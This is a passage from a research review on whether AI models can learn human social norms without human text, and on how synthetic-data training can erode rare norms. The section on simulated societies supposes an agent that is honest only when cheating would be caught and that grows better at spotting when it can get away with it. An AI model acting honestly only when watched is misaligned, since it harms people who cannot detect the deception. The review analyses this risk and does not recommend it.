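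The most direct evidence about people comes from *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025). The study used 250 three-second clips of two people doing everyday things together. In each trial, participants watched three clips and picked the odd one out based on what the people were doing. Two clips count as similar if participants tended to pick neither as the odd one out, and a model scores well if it represents the same clips as similar. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in people's judgments that the model accounts for. Its practical maximum is about 0.213 because people disagree with one another.

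| Model | $R^2$ | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, smaller version | 0.058 | 27% |
| V-JEPA, larger version | 0.086 | 40% |
| Best video model before extra training | 0.124 | 58% |
| Text model given only captions | 0.134 | 63% |
| V-JEPA, smaller version, after extra training on human judgments | 0.165 | 78% |
| V-JEPA, larger version, after extra training on human judgments | 0.172 | 81% |

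A text model given only captions of the clips matched people's judgments better than any video model did before the extra training. The comparison is a little unfair to the video models, because whoever wrote a caption such as "a man comforts a woman" had already interpreted the clip. Even so, V-JEPA had been trained on far more human behaviour than any child sees (about a million hours of video for one version), and it had not organised that behaviour the way people do.

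The extra training changed less than 2% of the parameters and used human judgments on 200 of the clips. Garcia and Isik tested the models on the other 50. The training nearly tripled the smaller V-JEPA's score. When they trained a model to copy the text model's similarities instead, it reached only 0.123. So the footage contained socially relevant information that the captions missed, and the models needed a modest amount of human guidance to use it. The guidance contained no words, but it came from people who had grown up with language. Most were young (their average age was 19.5) and all came through one American university, so other people may see social behaviour differently.

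Some of the missing information is simple. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) reduced each silent clip to twelve numbers giving the two people's positions in space and the directions they faced. These predicted people's ratings almost as well as the positions of 45 points on each body. The full set of points beat 99% of the more than 350 vision networks at predicting ratings of how much the two people faced each other, and 76% at predicting ratings of whether they were communicating. Qin and Isik think that working out motives and intentions probably takes more information. In the wallet clip, the twelve numbers would show the man approaching the woman and facing her, but not whether he was returning the wallet or asking for directions.

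Developers who want a more capable video model often bring language back in. Wang and colleagues used no captions for their videos, but they trained the model to match an image encoder that had learned from captioned images, and they built part of it from a text model. A version that only reconstructed pixels named the action correctly in 47.2% of clips, compared with 70.7% for one that only matched the image encoder. Their combined method reached 75.8%. Further training on video prediction raised its score on a test of fine movements from 36.9% to 56.9%, but its action-naming score only to 76.9%. Naming actions favours models that have had contact with language, but these results are still what one would expect if video mainly teaches how things move and words teach which differences between actions people care about.

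### When someone is mistaken

In the wallet clip, the woman might reach into her bag to pay for her bus ticket because she believes her wallet is there. To predict this, a model has to separate what she believes from what is true. Psychologists usually test this ability with the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the toy to a box, and a child says where Sally will look when she comes back.

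Video generators often show people acting in ways that don't fit their state of mind. *MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 generators a starting picture and a description of what someone in it believed, wanted or noticed, but not what the person would do. For example, a man who wrongly believes that something is in a box should open the box. The generators showed the right action in only 11.9% to 59.5% of cases, although their videos scored 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5 for physical and everyday plausibility. They often had characters act on the true situation instead of on their own beliefs, which the benchmark calls "Omniscient Bias". These generators understand written prompts, which if anything helped them, so the result isn't about models without language.

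Ordinary footage may encourage this mistake because people's beliefs about their surroundings are usually true. If people are right about where things are in 99 of every 100 clips, a model that ignores beliefs and predicts from the facts will lose very little accuracy. It has to learn about false beliefs from the one clip in 100 where someone is wrong.

That clip may also be too short. In *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted thirty classic psychology experiments by whether a video of five to ten seconds could show them. Following someone's gaze, queueing, and helping someone who can't reach an object all fit. None of the five experiments on mental states did, including the Sally-Anne task and one on telling deliberate acts from accidents, and neither did an experiment on how people respond to broken norms. The BabyView model trained on clips of about two seconds, so no single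 clip could show Sally leaving and returning.

There is good evidence that a model can understand false beliefs without language. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song (2018) trained a network to predict how simulated agents would move around a grid, using only observations of their behaviour. The network passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. But a grid is far easier to interpret than a street, and a researcher can fill it with as many mistaken agents as the network needs. A developer could try to provide similar examples in video by choosing longer clips in which people are wrong about something.

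### What children understand before they speak

Studies of young children also help show what people learn without words, although children are exposed to language from the start. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo et al. (2023) found that babies can work out what someone is reaching for before they can reach for things themselves. So understanding simple goals doesn't require being able to speak, or even having performed the action.

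The evidence on beliefs is much weaker than it looked 15 years ago. A well-known 2007 experiment suggested that two-year-olds expect people to act on false beliefs, but *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) did not reproduce the result. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) suggested that 18-month-olds might keep track of whether someone knows something, without representing what a mistaken person believes. But toddlers may not do even that. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tracked where 521 toddlers and 703 adults looked as they waited for a character to act. The adults' gaze differed depending on whether the character knew something, but the toddlers' gaze did not. In pilot studies, toddlers had anticipated simple goals, so they could follow this kind of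 scene.

Babies' moral preferences are in doubt too. In another famous 2007 experiment, babies preferred a character who helped someone up a hill to one who pushed them down. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues repeated it in 37 laboratories for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, and 49.34% of the babies who watched this scene chose the helper, no different from chance. The preference may be weaker than researchers had thought, or appear later. Either way, the 2007 result is no longer good evidence that watching people is enough to make someone favour the kind ones.

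### Deaf people with little access to language

Deaf children give a better comparison, because some grow up seeing people every day without sharing a language with them. Only about 5% to 10% have deaf parents who sign. Most of the rest have hearing parents who never become fluent signers, and those children may start learning a sign language only when they go to school.

*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews how this affects children's understanding of beliefs. In one Australian study, Peterson and Siegal gave four groups of children three false-belief tasks.

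| Group | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf children who learned to sign late | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf children who communicated in speech | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Deaf children from signing families | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Hearing children | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

Deaf children who had signed at home did as well as hearing children, so deafness itself can't explain the delay. Teachers also rated the three deaf groups as about equally good at language by then, so early access to language seems to have mattered. Later access may matter too. In a study of older children in Estonia and Sweden, those who had signed from birth averaged 82% on a set of tests about other minds if their schools used sign language, but 56% if their schools taught through speech.

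A child might also fail because they don't follow the question. To rule this out, Meristo and colleagues showed toddlers a silent cartoon in which a mouse changes its hiding place while a cat is away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first towards the place where the cat would wrongly expect the mouse. None of the ten with hearing loss did, although both groups did equally well when the cat had seen the mouse move. This is weak evidence because the groups were tiny and the cartoon relies on the same kind of anticipatory looking that other laboratories have had trouble reproducing. However, the delay also appears in other tasks that use very little language, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* concludes that children need language to develop this reasoning, not only to follow the instructions.

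Nicaragua had no widely shared sign language until the late 1970s, when deaf children brought together at a school in Managua began to create one. The first group had few signs for mental states such as "know" and "think". In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas tested signers with a picture story in which one boy moves a toy while another is out of the room. According to Scientific American, signers whose version of the language included words for mental states were more likely to choose the ending in which the second boy looks for the toy where it had been. Some of the first group improved over two years as they learned more of these signs. In a separate study that Meristo and Surian describe, 10 of 11 people who learned the language before age ten passed a false-belief test, compared with 4 of 11 who learned it after twelve.

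The closest human parallel to a model trained on silent video is a homesigner, a deaf person who has never learned a shared language and communicates through gestures worked out with their family. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35. Each saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four and discovered that those cookies were ceramic. They then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose, and earned money for a right answer. All four wrongly predicted that the newcomer, who didn't know about the ceramic cookies, would choose the plate with two real ones. They made the same kind of mistake with a matchbox that contained a key, although they had no difficulty identifying what another person could see from across a table.

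The homesigners answered according to what was really there, as the video generators tended to. But only four homesigners were tested. Half of the first-group signers passed the cookie test, and so did half of a group of hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling. If each homesigner also had a 50% chance of passing, all four would still fail about one time in 16. The Spanish speakers' results also suggest that having a full language isn't enough to pass, and that schooling or familiarity with such games may help. Gagne and Coppola also raise the possibility that deaf people get used to people who can hear knowing things they don't, and so expect the newcomer to know about the cookies.

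### How far the comparison with people goes

Someone can fail a false-belief test and still deal well with other people. The homesigners had ordinary social lives and jobs. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* found that first-group signers easily switched between several characters' perspectives when telling stories. The studies suggest a specific difficulty with predicting what someone who holds a false belief will do.

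The human evidence is more worrying for video training because homesigners have advantages that models lack. As well as watching people, they ask for things, make mistakes and see how others react. They also have human brains, which may come prepared to understand other people. If a person can still be unsure what someone with a false belief will do after three decades of this experience, footage alone seems like a poor way to teach a model to predict it.

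Models also have some advantages over people. A million hours of video is about 170 years of 16-hour days, and a developer can choose footage of things a person might rarely see. The BabyView model trained on only about 1,500 hours, roughly four months of a toddler's waking life, so its failures would be weak evidence of what larger models could learn. Language may also help people in ways that don't apply to a model. Hearing "she thinks it's in her bag" gives a child information, but it may also train their attention or give them a way to keep two versions of events in mind. Rabinowitz and colleagues' network needed no such help. The human evidence is therefore a reason to test whether video models can understand beliefs, but not a good basis for predicting that they must fail.

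### Training data with no people in it

Some pretraining data contains no people. A program can generate any number of strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, such as ( [ ] { } ). To predict the next bracket, a model has to track which ones are still open. Researchers call this procedural data. Other examples include simple algorithms and grids of cells that change according to fixed rules.

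*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned language tasks better after first training on such data. In one experiment, with a billion-parameter model, data from formal languages (sets of strings built by strict rules, like the brackets) helped more per token than ordinary language. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) mentions stranger cases, in which training on music improved language models and training on formal languages improved vision models. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different tasks build useful structure in different parts of the network.

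The skills that transfer seem to be ways of keeping track of information, such as remembering, copying and matching. They could help a model understand people once it has text to learn from. For example, "Ann thinks that Ben thinks the wallet is hers" nests one thought inside another, much like nested brackets. But training on strings of brackets wouldn't teach a model that Ben should return the wallet.

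These experiments show that other data can supply part of what language models gain from human writing. They don't show that a model could do without human language, because the language models tested also trained on it. This partial overlap creates a risk to a model's values that capability tests wouldn't reveal. A developer with a fixed budget might replace some human text with procedural data, see the same scores in reading and mathematics, and not notice that the model had read far fewer quarrels, apologies and promises.

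### Playing against itself

In self-play, a model learns from tasks it creates or games it plays with copies of itself. *Absolute Zero* (2025) applies this to programming. The model writes a small program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the correct output. The model then practises predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code also filters out faulty tasks, and the model uses the valid ones as examples when it writes new tasks.

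The paper's full title includes the phrase "zero data", but the method starts with a pretrained language model, so the model begins with whatever it has already learned about people from text. Self-play then needs no further human examples. The paper is better evidence about adding a new kind of training than about replacing human text.

This kind of training doesn't check how people treat each other. Suppose the model writes a program to split a restaurant bill, and the program charges everything to the poorest diner. A prediction of the output is correct if it matches what the program produces, even if the split is unfair. Practice like this could make a model much better at working out who will pay without giving it any reason to care about fairness.

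### Could simulated societies teach cooperation?

A simulation could include other agents, and a model might then learn to treat them well because cheating doesn't pay. Imagine a simulated town where the model finds a neighbour's wallet containing £50. The two of them trade every day, and each trade is worth £5 to the model. If the neighbour discovers the theft, the trading stops for good. A model that cares only about money should return the wallet when

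$$q \cdot b \cdot \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} > w$$

where $w$ is the money in the wallet, $b$ is the value of a day's trade, $q$ is the chance that the neighbour finds out, and $\delta$ is the chance on any day that the two will meet again the next day. With $\delta$ at 0.95, the model can expect 19 more days of trading, worth £95.

| Who lost the wallet | Expected loss from keeping it | What pays |
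|---|---|---|
| A neighbour who always finds out | £95 | Returning it |
| A neighbour who finds out half the time | £47.50 | Keeping it |
| A stranger the model will never meet again | £0 | Keeping it |

A simulated society can teach cooperation without any human text, but it rewards honesty towards those who can retaliate. The people who most need an AI system to be honest may be those who would never notice if it wasn't, such as a customer who overpaid by £50.

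A designer could try to fix this by making sure thieves in the simulation always get caught. The model might then learn simply to return wallets, much as Scott Alexander suggested that children learn never to steal because they are so bad at it. But a rule of returning wallets only when theft would be caught would earn exactly the same rewards in that town. The two rules would lead to different behaviour only when the model could get away with theft, and a more capable model may be better at recognising when it can.

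The designer could also change the reward, for example by taking points away whenever the model's actions leave someone else worse off. Returning the wallet could then earn a higher reward than keeping it, even if nobody was watching. This might work well, but the concern for others would come from the designer, who would have to decide in advance what counts as harm and how much it matters. Rewards that leave out harm to others can produce very competent agents that ignore norms, much like the planning program in the NormGym tests.

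Norms that people maintain mainly by talking, such as keeping a promise or apologising properly, are also hard to teach without words. Simulated agents could learn these only if they could make promises and complain about broken ones. Developers could let them invent a language, but the agents' promises might then work quite differently from ours. Filling the simulation with language models that can already talk would be easier, but those models would bring whatever they had learned from human writing.

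## What is lost when models train on model-written text

A language model can fill a training set with promises, apologies and arguments like those it learned from people, but some of what people wrote may be missing. If the next model trains on this text and then generates training text for another model, the losses can add up. The resulting loss of diversity or quality is called model collapse.

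Researchers don't agree on what counts as collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Depending on the definition, a model has collapsed when it predicts real data worse, when its output covers a narrower range, or when extra training data helps less than it used to. The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In one experiment they describe, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while another group disagreed because the error had not kept growing.

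The most useful definition of model collapse for studying a model's values is the disappearance of rare material. A model could lose information about a norm that only a small community follows while its average performance hardly changes.

### How a norm can disappear by chance

In some cultures, a polite guest refuses food at first and expects the host to offer again. Suppose that a share $p$ of human-written documents contains this norm. A developer trains a model on $n$ of these documents, has it write $n$ new ones, discards the originals and trains the next model on the new documents. Suppose also that every model copies without bias, so that it mentions the norm exactly as often as its training documents do. The new documents are still a random sample, and the chance that none of them mentions the norm is

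$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of documents contain a norm, a random sample of 10,000 will include about 100 of them, and the chance that it includes none is negligible. If only one document in 10,000 contains the norm, the chance that the sample includes none is 37%.

Even if a norm survives the first step, its share of the text can still drift in later ones. With $p$ at 1%, the share typically moves by about 0.1 percentage points in one generation. If it slips to 0.9%, the next model trains on text with a 0.9% share, and nothing pulls the share back towards 1%. If the share reaches zero, the norm is permanently lost, because no later model in the chain will train on text that contains it.

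If the chain goes on long enough, the norm ends up in either no documents or all of them. Because copying is unbiased, the average share across many such chains stays at $p$, so a fraction $p$ of the chains must end with the norm in every document. In the rest, the norm vanishes, which gives a probability of $1-p$, or 99% in this example.

The average share stays at 1%, even though 99 chains in 100 lose the norm. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what is likely to happen in a single chain, since a developer can't afford to run many chains and average the results.

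How long the loss takes is a separate question. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the chance of having lost the norm after $k$ generations is at most

$$e^{-np\,g_k}$$

where $g_k$ is 1 after one generation, about 0.17 after ten and about 0.02 after 100. Their simulations came close to this limit. For $n$ = 10,000 it gives:

| Documents that contain the norm at first | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
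|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 14% |

The number of documents that contain the norm matters more here than their share of the total. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens might hold 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. A norm found in one document per million would then appear in 15,000 documents. Chance alone would almost certainly not remove it within 100 generations, which would span a century at one new model a year.

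*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "total collapse" for when a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, ends up producing a single token. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with as much text as the web holds, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

When a developer builds synthetic text from a small sample, rare norms are more likely to be missing by chance. Kim and colleagues' rewriting experiment started from 164,000 web documents. A norm found in one document per 100,000 would have had a 19% chance of being absent from that sample before any rewriting began.

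### Keeping the old documents

Suppose the developer keeps every document instead. The first model's $n$ documents join the $n$ human ones, the second model trains on both sets, and so on. The second batch makes up half of the pool when it arrives, the third batch a third, and the $t$-th batch $1/t$. A chance error in the $t$-th batch therefore moves the norm's overall share by only $1/t$ as much as before. Variance depends on the square of this, so

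$$\text{variance} < \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The first term is for the human documents, which are themselves a sample of what people write. With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 10,000, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.13 percentage points, however many generations follow. If the developer instead discards the old documents each time, the standard deviation reaches about 0.3 points after ten generations and one point after 100, as large as the original share.

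When the pool holds 100 batches, only 1% of it is human writing, but the norm still appears in about 1% of the documents. So the human share of the web could fall very low without human norms disappearing from it, as long as models copy those norms faithfully.

The early warnings about model collapse came from experiments that discarded the old data. Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2023 and published a version in *Nature* in 2024, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity on real text rose, fell somewhat, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In separate notes on the *Nature* paper, Schaeffer objects that even the milder experiment, which retained some of the original data, kept only a random 10% of it.

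*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it avoided the runaway rise in error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) showed that the same factor of $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, limits the error across a large family of statistical models.

A real developer is between the two cases, because old text stays available but no training budget can grow with the pool forever. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but trained each new model on a sample of fixed size, and performance declined slowly. In this setup, one model might miss the guest's norm and a later one might pick it up again, because the norm is still in the pool.

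### Testing the calculation on real text

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested whether chance alone could explain the loss of rare words. Le trained simple models that predict each word from the previous two on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some taken fresh from the book and the rest written by the previous model.

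| Training text in each generation | Rare words kept after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| All written by the previous model | 20% |
| 10% from the book | 49% |
| 30% from the book | 75% |
| 50% from the book | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |

A calculation based only on random sampling, much like the one above, predicted these results to within one percentage point, except for the last row, which it did not cover. Even a little fresh human text helped a lot. In any one generation, the 10% from the book contained only 15% of the rare words, but over time it kept restoring words that the chain had lost.

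The calculation was less accurate for OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model that Le tested on Wikipedia text. After ten generations of training on its own output, the model kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Each generation restarted from the original pretrained model, which probably restored some of the lost words. A developer who pretrains a new model from scratch on synthetic text has no earlier model to restore them.

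### When copying is biased

Real models don't copy perfectly. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error behind model collapse: the training sample is finite, the model can't represent every pattern, and training doesn't find the best version of the model. Errors from a finite sample are as likely to raise a norm's share as to lower it, but the other two can shift it in the same direction every time.

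Suppose that each model mentions the guest's norm a little less often than its training documents do. If the developer discards old text, a 5% shortfall multiplies the norm's share by 0.95 in every generation. If the developer keeps it, only the newest batch has the new shortfall, so the share falls more slowly. Starting from 1%, the average share after ten rounds of model writing would be:

| How often each model mentions the norm, compared with its training text | Old text discarded | Old text kept |
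|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1% | 1% |
| 5% less often | 0.60% | 0.90% |
| Half as often | 0.001% | 0.34% |

Keeping the original human documents in the training data slows this kind of loss but doesn't stop it. The norm never disappears completely, but it becomes a smaller part of what a model learns. Whether keeping those documents protects a norm therefore depends mostly on how biased the models' writing is, which researchers have measured much less for norms than for language.

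### What disappears first from language

Psychologists have studied biased copying in people through iterated learning, in which one person learns a small invented language, the next learns it from the first person's output, and so on. The language tends to become more regular and easier to learn. If nobody has to use it to communicate, it can also lose distinctions between meanings.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeated this with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, and that copy wrote the next set. They then counted how often 50 kinds of grammatical construction appeared in the English passages.

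| Kind of construction | Invented example | Average generation at which it was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on context and the speaker's purpose | "Who reads a stranger's diary?" as a rebuke | 4.2 |
| Depends partly on word forms | "The diary was read" | 6.1 |
| Depends only on sentence structure | "Ann read the diary" | 8.7 |

People often express norms through constructions of the first kind, as in the rebuke about the diary, so losing them early could remove some of the subtler ways that text conveys disapproval. But these constructions were already rarer, and frequency alone predicted survival fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. The order in which constructions disappeared may therefore depend more on how common each one was than on how much it requires understanding people. Guo and colleagues also measured what the models wrote, and a model that has stopped writing rhetorical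 questions may still understand them.

Filtering helped only when it selected for content. In one version, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. Guo and colleagues kept the top-scoring 70%. They then measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This measure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the content filter, but fell to 0.31 without a filter and to 0.33 when they kept a random 70%.

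Irregular verbs also became rarer, starting with the least common. By the third generation, "wrung" was turning into "wringed", while "went" mostly survived all ten. Exceptions to moral rules might disappear in a similar way, though nobody appears to have tested this. Most text about lying condemns it, and only a little describes a lie that protects a younger brother. A chain of models might keep the rule and gradually lose the exception, which would make its moral judgments simpler and harsher.

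### One round of synthetic pretraining

Developers who use synthetic text today usually mix it with human text, and a model may learn from only one round of it. To study this case, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web documents that a model had rephrased in encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers, and textbook-style text that the model had written from only keywords or an outline.

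Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mix of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone at larger data budgets. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse than web text. A mix with one third textbook-style text overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds did not. In a finer search over about 400 more models, the best share of encyclopedia-like text was consistently near 30%, while the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% for smaller models and budgets.

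These results are evidence against the idea that any synthetic text ruins a model. They may slightly overstate the benefit of rephrasing, though, because the web text was unfiltered and rewriting it also cleaned it up. Larger models didn't necessarily produce better training text, since encyclopedia-like text from a 70-billion-parameter model was worse for training than text from an 8-billion-parameter one.

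Kang and colleagues measured loss, not values, but their best mix gives a rough idea of how much a single round could weaken a norm. Suppose synthetic text makes up 30% of a fixed budget and never mentions the guest's norm. The norm's share of the text would fall from 1% to 0.7%, or only to 0.85% if rewriting preserved half of the mentions. A single round with this much synthetic text is unlikely to erase a reasonably common norm, though it could weaken a rare one.

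### Evidence closer to norms

Rare words and grammar are only indirect evidence about values. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gives more direct evidence by testing whether synthetic text strengthens stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions and then on biographies it had written. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half the text. In the "few-shot" version, it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one.

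After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. Proskurina and colleagues compared how often it correctly identified the profession of men and women in the same job, then combined the differences into one gap. A larger gap means less equal treatment. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

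| Round of training on its own text | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In both versions the gap grew in the first round, when general knowledge had barely fallen. Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" and see it as an early warning. The changes mostly exaggerated existing patterns. For example, the model became relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors.

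The later rounds are harder to interpret. In the few-shot version, the gap returned almost to its starting size, but by then the model was scoring near chance on MMLU and had become worse at recognising everyone's profession, which can make a model look fairer. Proskurina and colleagues also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the model's language was still improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text. Model-written text tends to be predictable, so falling perplexity on it is weak evidence that the model handled human writing well.

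A cleaner comparison restarted from the same model in every round, so that only the text changed. In the seeded version, the gap rose to 17.5 after one round and was 17.9 after five, while the MMLU score fell by only three points. This suggests that synthetic text can strengthen a stereotype without much loss of ability. Nearly all of the increase came in the first round, so the result doesn't show that the effect keeps growing.

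Other tests of bias gave conflicting results. In the seeded version without restarts, one score for social bias doubled, from 0.51 to 1.02, but the model's preference for stereotyped sentences on another test fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. None of these tests measured the model's views on whether men should be nurses. The gap most resembles a tendency to treat people unequally, which would matter if the model were used to sort job applications.

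The direction of a model's bias isn't always easy to predict from its training data. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which the early language model GPT-2 came to favour right-leaning media after repeated fine-tuning that began with a politically balanced set of American news. A norm that is common in human writing could therefore also become less common if models happen to be biased against it.

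### Which norms are most exposed

A norm like "stealing is wrong" appears in so many documents and forms that neither chance nor a moderate bias is likely to remove it. Norms that few people write about are most at risk, and many of these belong to small communities. Jarvis and colleagues point out that the reassuring calculation about trillions of models assumes a vast amount of data, which many languages don't have. Losing a few documents matters if a language has only a few dozen that explain how to behave at a funeral.

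These communities may also end up with a larger share of synthetic text. Jarvis and colleagues argue that AI makes text easy to produce everywhere, while people in poorer communities publish less human writing online, so model-written text could outweigh human text in their languages sooner. They also warn that a community might have to publish synthetic text just to keep its language visible in training data. The forecast is plausible, but they don't support it with measurements.

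New norms are vulnerable for a different reason. When people begin to object to a word or reclaim an insult, most existing text still uses the word in the old way. A model that favours common usage will reproduce the old usage, and the next model will be trained on even more of it. Jarvis and colleagues call this tendency to keep older or dominant views in place "value-lock".

Losing rare material could also remove some vices. Suppose a chain of models exaggerates whatever is common, and the dishonest clerk's weight in the earlier example falls from 20% to 10%. The model would then falsify the figure in 13.5% of runs instead of 22%. Jarvis and colleagues mention a related hope, that repeated copying might discard errors because there are many ways to be wrong and no single one dominates. But a chain that exaggerates common patterns would also lose rare virtues. Whistleblowing, for example,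 is probably much rarer in text than going along with an employer.

Collapse is therefore a greater threat to the variety of human norms than to the most widely shared ones. It also bears more directly on norm knowledge than on disposition. A model that had never heard of the guest's norm might still want to be a good host, and would take the food away after the first refusal. (A student may also pick up values peculiar to its teacher, which can happen even when nothing rare is lost.)

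### Whether human data and filtering prevent the loss

Developers can address much of this worry by keeping their human text and filtering model-written text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading developers have already collected large amounts of human data, and think a catastrophic decline in performance is unlikely. The experiments support this view, but Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some rare material to disappear, and say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

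Filtering can make this worse if the filter prefers text that looks typical. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's passages to which the model assigned the highest probability, the chain retained 5% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with 57% when a random half was kept. In the simpler models trained on Darwin, a filter that favoured rare words kept more of them, but it also kept more mistakes, which made the models worse at predicting human text.

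In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved, for a simple statistical model, that diversity shrinks towards zero when a filter compares synthetic data with a narrow sample of real data, even if the developer keeps all the earlier data. For example, a developer might keep only the model-written advice that resembles advice columns from one country. Each round of filtering would seem to improve quality while removing more of the guest's norm. Word filters can do similar damage. Jarvis and colleagues cite a well-known web collection that excluded every document containing any of about 400 banned words, including documents in which people were reclaiming those words.

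Guo and colleagues' content filter did better, but it checked only whether text communicated clearly. A clear passage can still leave out a minority's norm. A program can check mathematics or code but not a norm about hospitality, so the developer would have to ask people who follow the norm, or at least compare the synthetic text with a broad sample of their writing.

An archive of human text also can't include norms that people develop after it is collected. Le tested a simple version of this problem by training OPT-125m on sentences about which city each of 2,000 invented people lived in. In the fastest-changing version, 40% of the people moved between model generations. When 30% of the text was up to date and the rest came from the previous model, continuing to train the same model left it giving an outdated city for 21% of the people. Restarting from the original pretrained model reduced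 this to 8%, and using only up-to-date text reduced it to 3% or less. These figures don't apply directly to norms, because norms change more slowly and old and new ones can coexist. But the mechanism might apply, since a model that accurately copies an old norm is still out of date.

Developers therefore need new human writing, and AI may reduce the supply. In a mathematical model, Le assumes that people ask an AI whenever they gain more from that than from finding the answer themselves, and then write down what it told them. Later AIs learn from what they wrote. If the effort of finding an answer offsets 30% of the value of getting it right, people keep switching to the AI until it is right only 70% of the time. If they can check its answers with little effort, its accuracy settles at about 93%. Le hasn't tested this with real users.

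The same thing could happen with the guest's norm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to behave at dinner with a friend's family, gets an answer that leaves out the norm, and repeats the advice in a blog post. A developer would count the post as human writing, and a filter for AI text might miss it, but it would contain only the chatbot's advice. A post by someone whose family follows the norm would do much more to keep the norm in the training data.

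## How a generating model passes its values to the model trained on its text

Developers usually generate synthetic text with an assistant model whose post-training has already changed which human norms it expresses. A model trained on that text may therefore learn an altered version of those norms, along with tendencies specific to the assistant.

A teacher model that is slightly too relaxed about white lies could pass that attitude to the student in different ways, depending on what the developer uses the teacher for.

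| What the teacher does | How its attitude could reach the student |
|---|---|
| Writes new advice columns | The columns tell readers that white lies are fine |
| Rewrites human columns | The advice stays the same, but "you lied" becomes "you weren't entirely upfront" |
| Chooses which human columns to keep | Columns that forgive liars survive more often |
| Solves algebra problems | Small habits of wording that have nothing to do with lying |

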